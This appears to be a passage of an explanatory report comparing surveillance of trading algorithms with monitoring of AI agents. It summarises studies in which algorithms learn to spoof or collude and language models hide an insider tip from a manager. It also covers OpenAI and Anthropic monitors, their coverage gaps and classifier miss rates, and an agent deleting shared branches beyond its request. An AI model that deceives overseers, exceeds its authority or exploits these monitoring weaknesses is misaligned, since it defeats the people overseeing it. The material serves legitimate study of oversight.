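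The SEC found that Knight had violated the Market Access Rule. The firm had no adequate automatic limits, no written procedure for checking new router code, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC attributed to an unintentional drafting error. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading, but had fixed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

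### Warnings that don't stop anything

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss. But a warning is useful only if somebody reads it, understands it and has the authority to stop the system. Knight's technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading, although they could have disconnected it without first finding the fault.

Citigroup had both automatic blocks and people watching for alerts on 2 May 2022, when one of its London traders mistakenly created a $444 billion order covering 349 stocks. The trader wanted to sell $58 million worth of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. According to the FCA, a pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and the trader confirmed the rest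 even though the next screen showed its value as about $196 billion.

An algorithm started selling the shares in small pieces. Within six seconds, Citigroup's system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was short-staffed because of planned leave, and the team covering for it didn't act. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large UK banks and investment firms. That team emailed the covering team at 9:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

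The trader had already noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. Automatic controls had stopped or suspended orders worth about 94% of the original total, while the people monitoring the alerts had stopped nothing. The FCA and the PRA fined the firm a combined £61.6 million.

Someone who can block a system's orders may also be able to lift the block too soon. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs was accidentally sending thousands of options orders priced at $1. Its automatic blocks shut off outgoing orders when too many messages left at once, but an employee lifted several of them, according to the SEC. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority to do so and that nobody objected. Goldman sent about 16,000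 mispriced orders, which led to trades in about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes of the market opening. A firm therefore has to decide who may lift a block as well as who may impose one, as the EU rules do for throttles.

### Real-time alerts with delayed reviews

Suppliers of surveillance software often advertise "real-time surveillance", but usually only the alert is immediate. In A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window*, Justin Nathan, who runs surveillance at DimeTrades, says that "many firms would be glad to reach T+10, let alone T+0". T+10 means ten trading days after the trade. If a firm produces an alert in one second instead of one day, but an analyst still takes ten days to reach it, the total falls only from 11 days to 10.

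The delay is mostly a staffing problem. A small firm may have one compliance officer, who also handles money laundering checks. Larger firms have trouble predicting when they will need more people. Jason Shiu, a surveillance manager at Vanguard, prepared his team for a surge of bond alerts in April after US tariff announcements, but the surge came a month later and had other causes.

A slow review of possible manipulation can still be useful. Avalon's layering went on for almost six years, so a broker that reviewed the first cases after ten days and closed the account would have prevented nearly all of it. The same delay would not have helped Knight, which took its whole loss in 45 minutes of trading. Firms need people who can respond immediately to a runaway algorithm, but most could probably reduce manipulation more by shortening the review queue than by producing alerts faster.

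### The cost of blocking

A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but a false block stops a lawful trade. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares at $20, and its broker holds the order for ten minutes while someone approves it. If the price rises five cents in that time, the fund pays $50,000 more. Automatic checks are much faster, but even a tiny delay can matter to firms that compete on speed.

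Blocking everything that looks like manipulation would disrupt far more lawful trading. In the earlier example with 10 million order sequences, it would stop about 10,000 lawful sequences a day to prevent 90 violations.

Firms can block large errors with much less disruption. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets of shares above a total value since 2013, and London added a similar limit of $4 billion after the incident. That is about 69 times what the London trader wanted to sell, so it would rarely interfere with ordinary trading, but it is less than 1% of the mistaken order. A high limit can catch typing errors because the people who make them, unlike manipulators, aren't trying to stay below it. The London limit wouldn't stop a $3 billion mistake, so firms also need soft warnings at lower levels.

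Limits can still become too loose over time. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock if the price moved by a set percentage after the order arrived. The firm raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. The increase was reasonable, because the old threshold would probably have interrupted many ordinary trades. But nobody reviewed the new one for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Citigroup restored it four days later. A firm could avoid this by giving every temporary increase an end date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

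### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some US firms also set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds or kept no record of why their thresholds were reasonable. FINRA expects firms to document changes they make during the day and to check for manipulation after trading, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

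In the EU, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls after the May 2022 market crash. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had these controls, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA tells firms to check the original order, the smaller orders an algorithm makes from it, and the running total of those smaller orders. Knight's router would have failed the running-total check almost immediately. ESMA also wants firms to count how often each limit stops or flags an order, which could help them find soft warnings that appear so often that traders override them out of habit.

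The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's servers. But some firms hadn't documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. The FCA later said it had required two firms to give formal assurances that they would make progress.

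Market abuse surveillance was weaker at some of the ten firms, where few staff handled many alerts and investigations were slow. Ten firms are a small sample, but the difference would make sense, because a mistaken order costs a firm its own money, while manipulation by its traders mostly costs other people money.

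## What happens when the trader is a learning algorithm?

A trading firm has much less reason to question an algorithm that makes money than one that loses money. This is a particular problem when the algorithm finds its own strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that brought the highest rewards. If the reward is profit, the program may learn to manipulate prices or avoid competing, even though nobody told it to.

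### Two traders who stop competing

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a few well-informed speculators, usually two. In each round, the speculators learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. A "noise trader" adds a random order. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets one price for everyone. Other investors buy less as the price rises and ignore news. At the end of the round, each speculator earns the difference between the asset's value and its price on every share.

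Suppose that the asset is worth $6 more than usual, and that each share the speculators buy raises the price by one cent. Ignoring the noise trader, there are three interesting outcomes:

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 200 each | $4.00 | $400 each |
| Both hold back | 150 each | $3.00 | $450 each |
| Only one holds back | 225 and 150 | $3.75 | $506 and $338 |

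The speculators earn most together if both hold back, but each could then earn more by cheating. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise above the competitive level:

score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. An average profit of $437.50 in the example would score 0.75.

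They then let algorithms play the speculators, using a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. The situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. With 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the algorithm updates one of them:

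new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, the weight on new experience, was 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, was 0.95. The algorithms choose many orders at random at first, and later almost always choose the one with the highest estimate. They can't send each other messages.

### Retaliation and bad luck

With little random trading and many investors who ignored the news, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. To find out why the algorithms held back, Dou and colleagues changed the noise trader's order in one round after training, which moved the price. After a tiny change, the algorithms' trading stayed the same. After larger changes, their trading became more aggressive in the next round, by similar amounts whatever the size of the change, and then became less aggressive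 again.

A cartel might punish a suspected cheat in the same way, although here nobody had cheated. When the researchers hid the previous price from the algorithms, the score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that retaliation kept profits high in the simulation.

Retaliation doesn't work when there is a lot of random trading, because the price then reveals little about what the other speculator did. The algorithms still earned more than they would have under competition, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose one of them places a large buy order just as the noise trader also buys heavily. The price jumps, the algorithm loses money, and it stops placing large orders in that situation. If it had been lucky instead, it would have kept placing them until its estimate of their profit became more realistic. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, so the algorithms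 learn to avoid large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the retaliation "artificial intelligence".

Both mechanisms made prices less informative and the market less liquid, but they would probably need different remedies. A firm whose algorithm trades too cautiously could earn more by improving it, as the speculator who bought 225 shares did. Dou and colleagues think firms are unlikely to do this, because rivals would improve their algorithms too and everybody's profits would fall. But the prospect of lower profits later doesn't always stop members of ordinary cartels from cheating.

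No one knows whether any of this happens in real markets. Researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, Goldstein writes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum. He still considers the simulations credible because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't distinguish an experiment from real trading. But even if an algorithm can't distinguish the two, a strategy that works in a simple market may fail in a complicated one.

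The algorithms also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on their strategies. At one round per millisecond, that is 5.5 hours to 19 months of non-stop trading in a market whose rules never change. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator, but it would have to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave.

Goldstein also describes newer simulations with algorithms that plan ahead. When good news arrives, they buy together and push the price above the asset's value. This attracts investors who follow price trends, and the algorithms sell to them. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this scheme is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no bubble forms, it is hard to punish whoever failed to cooperate. The algorithms still sustained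 the scheme when enough investors followed trends.

### Algorithms that discover manipulation

A single algorithm can also learn to manipulate prices. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early reinforcement-learning model of spoofing, but it defines the manipulative actions in advance, so the program only had to learn when to use them. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) gives its program more freedom. At each of 21 steps, the program could buy or sell any amount up to a limit, as long as it ended with no shares.

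In the simulated market, a large order moves the price only slightly more than a small one, so a trader can profit by buying in small orders and selling in one large one. Suppose that every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares in ten orders of 100, paying $20.00 a share, then $20.01, and so on up to $20.09, for an average of $20.045. She then sells all 1,000 shares at once for $20.10 each and makes $55. If selling so many shares at once costs her an extra three cents a share, she still makes $25.

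With moderately volatile prices, the program learned to manipulate the market profitably without being told how it worked. It did better than a method that started with the correct formula for price movements and had to estimate only the numbers in it. In very volatile markets both methods failed, because random price movements hid the effect of their own trades. A spoofing alert would not catch this program, because it places no orders that are meant to go unfilled.

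In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) studied spoofing in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of these predicted price movements from the order book, so misleading orders could fool them. Byrd first trained a detector on 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from a program written to spoof. In a test, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest ones. Even with so few errors, about 88% of its alerts would be false if only 1 in 100,000 sequences were unlawful, as in the earlier example.

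Byrd then trained a program to maximise profit, and it learned to spoof without being encouraged to. But it had only six actions to choose from, including placing a buy order just below the best price, moving it as the price changed and cancelling it. These are the steps of a spoof, so spoofing was much easier to discover than it would be among all the orders a real trader could place.

Finally, Byrd used the detector to steer the program away from spoofing in two ways. The first reduced the program's reward for suspicious trades, so a $100 profit with a detector score of 0.9 counted as $10. The second checked how suspicious each possible action would look after the program's recent actions, and made the program less likely to choose the suspicious ones.

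| Program | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily loss per order-book trader* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Free to spoof | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Lower reward for suspicious trades | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

*Excluding the trader closest to the exchange.

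Byrd concludes that the steered programs learned to make money without spoofing. But they earned about 50 times as much as the program that couldn't cancel orders, and the order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much to the market as they did alongside that program. The steered programs may have found a lawful strategy that needed cancellations, or they may have learned to mislead the order-book traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. The second possibility remains open because Byrd used the same detector to train the programs and to judge the result. A detector not used in training would have been a better test. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only what the detector recognises.

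### Language models that trade

A trader that is a language model may also lie about what it did. In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional company. The model received a tip about a merger, traded on it, and hid the tip from its manager without being told to lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment shows little about how current models would behave.

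Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt the later part of the experiment with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the trade, each model was asked whether it had received non-public information beforehand, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly it favoured a false answer before it answered. This preference was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 for Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip than when the manager did. The differences depended heavily on the wording of the question, at 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

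Both models therefore took some account of whether a lie could mislead the manager. But an instruction to maximise returns made them more likely to conceal the tip even when this would cost them their gains, so they weren't simply pursuing profit. Telling them directly to conceal it had a much larger effect than giving them a reason to. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments don't show where the deceptive aim came from, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. The source matters for deciding who is to blame, but a compliance team that receives a false report has much the same problem either way. The tests also don't show how often current models would make the illegal trade, and neither model is among the strongest of 2026.

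Other researchers have looked for collusion between language models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulated markets by Agrawal and colleagues, in which sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model and on instructions about oversight or urgency. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) complicates such findings, because language models may trade above the competitive price even when they aren't cooperating.

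A better test is whether the models punish one another for cutting prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) looks for this punishment in models as recent as GPT-5.5. Some small models learned to respond to price cuts after training against scripted rivals, and these responses can sustain collusion between copies of the same model. The study used a simplified market, and its results don't show that language models can't collude or that real trading systems are safe.

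The Q-learning results may not apply to language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, though they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models had differing beliefs about the situation, which made coordination harder.

Harm can also come from several agents whose individual actions look innocent. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studies how the verdict on one request relates to a longer sequence of messages and trades. A model asked to approve one purchase might have no reason to refuse, even if other agents were promoting the same asset and preparing to sell it. As with Avalon's trades in shares and options, a reviewer would need to see all the activity together.

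### Who intended it?

Spoofing requires intent under the CFTC's guidance, so Byrd thinks a program that learns to spoof by accident may not break the US rule. Antitrust law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and the algorithms in their study had neither. Prosecutors convicted JPMorgan's metals traders partly with chats and former colleagues' testimony. With a Q-learning algorithm, they would have a table of 46,500 numbers instead of that evidence.

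A language model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave different answers across identical runs, so they had made no earlier choice to report. An agent that explains a suspicious trade afterwards could likewise be making up a reason. The instructions it received and any reasoning it wrote before the trade are better evidence, though they don't prove what caused the trade.

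Investigators can also look at the people responsible for the algorithm. A developer might have rewarded it for misleading other traders, or a manager might have read an alert about its orders and left it running. The first spoofing episode could be an accident, but that becomes much less plausible after several warnings. A regulator that couldn't prove spoofing could still penalise the firm for poor supervision without proving that anybody intended to manipulate the market.

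### Judging conduct by its effects

Goldstein wants regulators to reconsider their reliance on intent and communication. He argues that this approach made sense because people have trouble sustaining collusion without communicating, but algorithms may not have that trouble. Other investors lose the same amount whether or not anybody meant to harm them. If firms are liable only for what they intended, they also have a reason not to find out what their algorithms have learned.

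UK and EU law already judge some manipulation by its effects. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, an order that gives a misleading signal about supply or demand can count as manipulation without proof of intent. The trader can defend the order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The rule could cover a program that learns to spoof. It fits collusion less well, because a speculator who colludes by buying 150 shares instead of 200 isn't obviously misleading anyone.

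In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This is partly a dispute over definitions, but it also raises a serious practical problem. A trader may trade less because she is cautious, short of money, or unwilling to reveal what she knows, and a rule against trading too little would punish her for ordinary prudence.

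It would also be very hard to enforce. In the earlier example, two traders in a perfect cartel would buy 150 shares each if every share raised the price by one cent. But two honest competitors would also buy 150 each if every share raised the price by 1.33 cents. A regulator who assumed one cent when the true effect was 1.33 would therefore mistake full competition for a perfect cartel. The regulator would also have to estimate the asset's true value and how the market maker sets prices, both of which researchers know in a simulation.

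Algorithms offer one way around this that human traders don't. Nobody could rerun the Nasdaq dealers' decisions under different conditions to see whether they still avoided odd eighths, but a regulator could require a firm to test a copy of its algorithm in a simulator. The firm could change the price unexpectedly, as Dou and colleagues did, and see whether the algorithm retaliated. It could then hide past prices from the algorithm and see whether profits fell. This would give evidence of what the algorithm does without anyone having to decide what it intends. The test wouldn't catch algorithms that collude because of bad luck in training, since they don't retaliate, and a developer who knew the test could train an algorithm to pass it.

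### What regulators ask of firms

FINRA's 2026 oversight report discusses AI agents but creates no new obligations. It warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, that their decisions may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could harm investors or markets. It suggests that firms consider limiting what agents can do, recording their actions, and deciding when a person must be involved. Firms already do all of this for human traders. The warning about rewards is newer, and it seems to deserve attention because agents rewarded only for profit learned to spoof in the simulations.

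EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and again after a substantial update. This requirement is straightforward to apply to an algorithm that changes only when a programmer edits it, but one that keeps learning may change its strategy every day without such an edit. A firm could freeze the algorithm between tests, but the algorithm would then adapt more slowly to the market.

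*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time approval isn't enough and proposes continuous checks at several levels. A detector beside each model could block suspicious actions within milliseconds, while a second would search the whole firm's combined orders for agents that spoof together. Regulators would look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the results. The proposal draws on Byrd's experiment and similar work, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

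The Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements are also concerned about many firms using the same models. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, cites their warnings about similar behaviour across firms and dependence on a few suppliers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they made similar mistakes. If a popular model learned to manipulate prices, several firms could start doing so at once, and each firm's surveillance team would see only its own firm's part of the manipulation.

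Gong expects most financial agents to work under human supervision and within fixed limits for now. Researchers who design trading agents have paid less attention to such limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests controls that market rules require and finds that none of the academic designs it rates includes them. Commercial systems may have these controls, since their owners have to comply with the law, but a firm that builds on one of the academic designs would have to add them itself.

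## How are AI agents monitored today?

Developers mostly monitor AI agents after the fact, as banks monitor trades, but they also have controls that can block an action beforehand, much like a broker's pre-trade limits. The best public figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both monitor the agents their own employees use. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

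### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its system in March 2026, in *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. A monitor reviews the whole trajectory of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, within about 30 minutes of the run ending. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models. It sorts suspicious cases by severity, and people review the more serious ones.

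In five months the system checked tens of millions of trajectories, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them when OpenAI staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. No trajectory outside these tests reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 trajectories led to a moderate alert, depending on whether "tens of millions" means closer to 10 million or 100 million.

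OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees had reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. A bank can estimate its recall from tips in the same way, but both estimates are biased because people report only what they notice. The estimates are also less certain when there are few reports. If there were only ten, a monitor with a true recall of 74% on such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

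A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and if the model were scheming, the monitor might not report it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this concern but still prefer to use their strongest models for monitoring, partly because most of the misbehaviour they see comes from agents trying too hard to finish a task. They also check each trajectory several times with different models, including older ones.

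### Anthropic's monitor

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would show the public, among other things, how well people oversee a company's agents. Pistillo and colleagues combine it with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to estimate how much of the agents' work people see.

Anthropic's monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. AI models filter and summarise the alerts, and people then review about 50 transcripts a week, or one in 2,000 alerts and one in every 1 to 2 million transcripts.

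| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Internal coding agents | Agents on the most-used internal platform |
| Period | Five months, reported in March 2026 | A typical week, reported in August and September 2026 |
| Records checked | Tens of millions in total | About 50–100 million a week |
| Alerts | About 1,000 of moderate severity | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases sent to people | About 1,000 in total | About 50 a week |
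| Share of records sent to people | 0.001–0.01% | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The shares of records that staff look at, shown in the last row, aren't really comparable, though OpenAI's is 10 to 200 times as large as Anthropic's. A developer that saves a separate log for every subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task) will have many more records of the same work than one that saves the whole task together. OpenAI's 1,000 cases also can't be compared with Anthropic's 100,000, because they include OpenAI's own tests and leave out low-severity alerts.

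The number of cases that people see is easier to compare. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts average about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. This could be a coincidence, or both companies may escalate about as many cases as their reviewers can handle, as NASD did with SONAR.

Neither company has published what share of its alerts turn out to be real problems. If 1% of Anthropic's alerts were real problems, there would be 1,000 a week, and people would read at most 50 of them. Catching the rest would depend on the models that filter and summarise the alerts. Both companies have tested their automatic monitors much more than their human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated its filtering and summarising steps or its human reviews, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

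Reviewers who rely on an AI model's summary may adopt its conclusions. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent secretly promoted one option chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence. The trial was about research decisions, but someone who reads 50 cases that a model has picked from 100,000 depends on the model at least as much.

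### What the monitors don't cover

OpenAI said in March that its monitor missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, and that it was working to close the gap. If the same share applies to trajectories, as many as 10,000 to 100,000 could have gone unmonitored over the five months, many times the number of moderate alerts. These weren't a random sample, since an employee with an unusual setup may well be using agents for unusual work. A bank's experience with small, forgotten exchanges is therefore relevant. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

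A coverage percentage can also mislead if the developer's list of what it should be monitoring is incomplete. Before Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents, a smaller search had left out a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As at Dinosaur, contact with an outside organisation exposed the gap.

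Anthropic had a larger gap in a different kind of monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological and chemical weapons misuse didn't run on chats with the contractors who rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these unfiltered chats. A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so finding suspicious chats later meant going back to the raw transcripts. The failure is the same as at JPMorgan, where surveillance couldn't raise alerts on messages that never reached it, although the Anthropic chats were conversations with people rather than the work of agents.

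Outsiders have had little opportunity to check any of this. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't. The company now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk teams', so that they can verify safety practices and figures like these. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts voluntarily, but adds that this credit depends on it not having left out the worst ones.

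### From alert to shutdown

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that.

The agent ran for about 168 minutes, 150 of them after somebody had started looking at the case. An instant alert would have cut this to 153 minutes, so the faster monitors OpenAI is working on would have helped very little. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's documents that a reviewer should either quickly dismiss an alert as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. The review in this case took five times as long, though the target may be newer than the incident. Knight's technicians also spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router was still trading.

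Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week, or within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to stop an agent that keeps misbehaving in the same way, and would have been soon enough to stop Avalon's traders, but it is far too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database.

A single large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 alerts and people read 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. In an emergency, the company would surely add reviewers and read faster, but nobody has shown how much faster.

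### Approving actions in advance

Some actions are too dangerous to review afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop paying attention. Some turned the requests off altogether. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, an AI classifier takes over most of these decisions:

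1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can review later.
2. For everything else, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check would block the action, the classifier reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision.

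The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes these because an agent could persuade the classifier that a dangerous command is safe, and because the results might include hostile instructions from a web page or file. In tests, the classifier did worse when it received the explanations and results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

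OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, reads everything. Anthropic sees the two approaches as complementary. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can find bad intentions behind an action that looks harmless, while a classifier that ignores the reasoning can stop a dangerous action even if the agent's explanation sounds innocent.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | Number of actions | Error rate of the quick check | Error rate of the full process |
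|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check reduces false blocks from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic emphasises the 17% miss rate, which is the most realistic and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

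In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such an action because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

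False blocks do less harm here than in a market. A blocked agent receives the reason and can usually find another way to do the task, while a pension fund whose order is held up usually can't try again at the same price. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five out of six blocks will be false. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user, and if no user is present, the process ends.

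Blocks alone are weak evidence that the classifier is useful. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that never does anything dangerous would still have about a 10% chance of being blocked at least once in a session with 26 checked actions.

### Do people make better approvers?

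Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared auto mode with human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. The testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals give these results:

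| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers stopped only 6, or about 5%. Using both would therefore have raised the total caught only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

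Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This evidence is more relevant to agent monitoring than the baggage-image experiments, because the testers were doing something close to the real job. But they were working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't harm them, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison. The gap is so large, though, that neither point is likely to explain all of it.

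Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. However, users chose their mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

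In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem lies in how developers design oversight. Users have to approve actions, follow the agent's plan and foresee what could go wrong while doing their own work, and they are given far more information than they can read. Long use of automated systems also weakens the skills people need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue.

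By this argument, auto mode could make oversight worse, because users who approve fewer actions get less practice. But users in Anthropic's data reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them and only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference could mean that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to hundreds of small ones, although plans may also need correcting more often.

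In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users will probably review those changes better if they haven't already approved 50 routine commands that day.

### Comparing groups of agents

A monitor can miss misconduct that it hasn't been instructed to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a software fault but looked up the finished fix in the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, classified this as a routine step and identified the problem only after receiving a report that described it.

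Zhong and colleagues' tool, also called Hodoscope, doesn't try to decide what counts as misconduct. It compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same test, and shows people where one group behaves differently:

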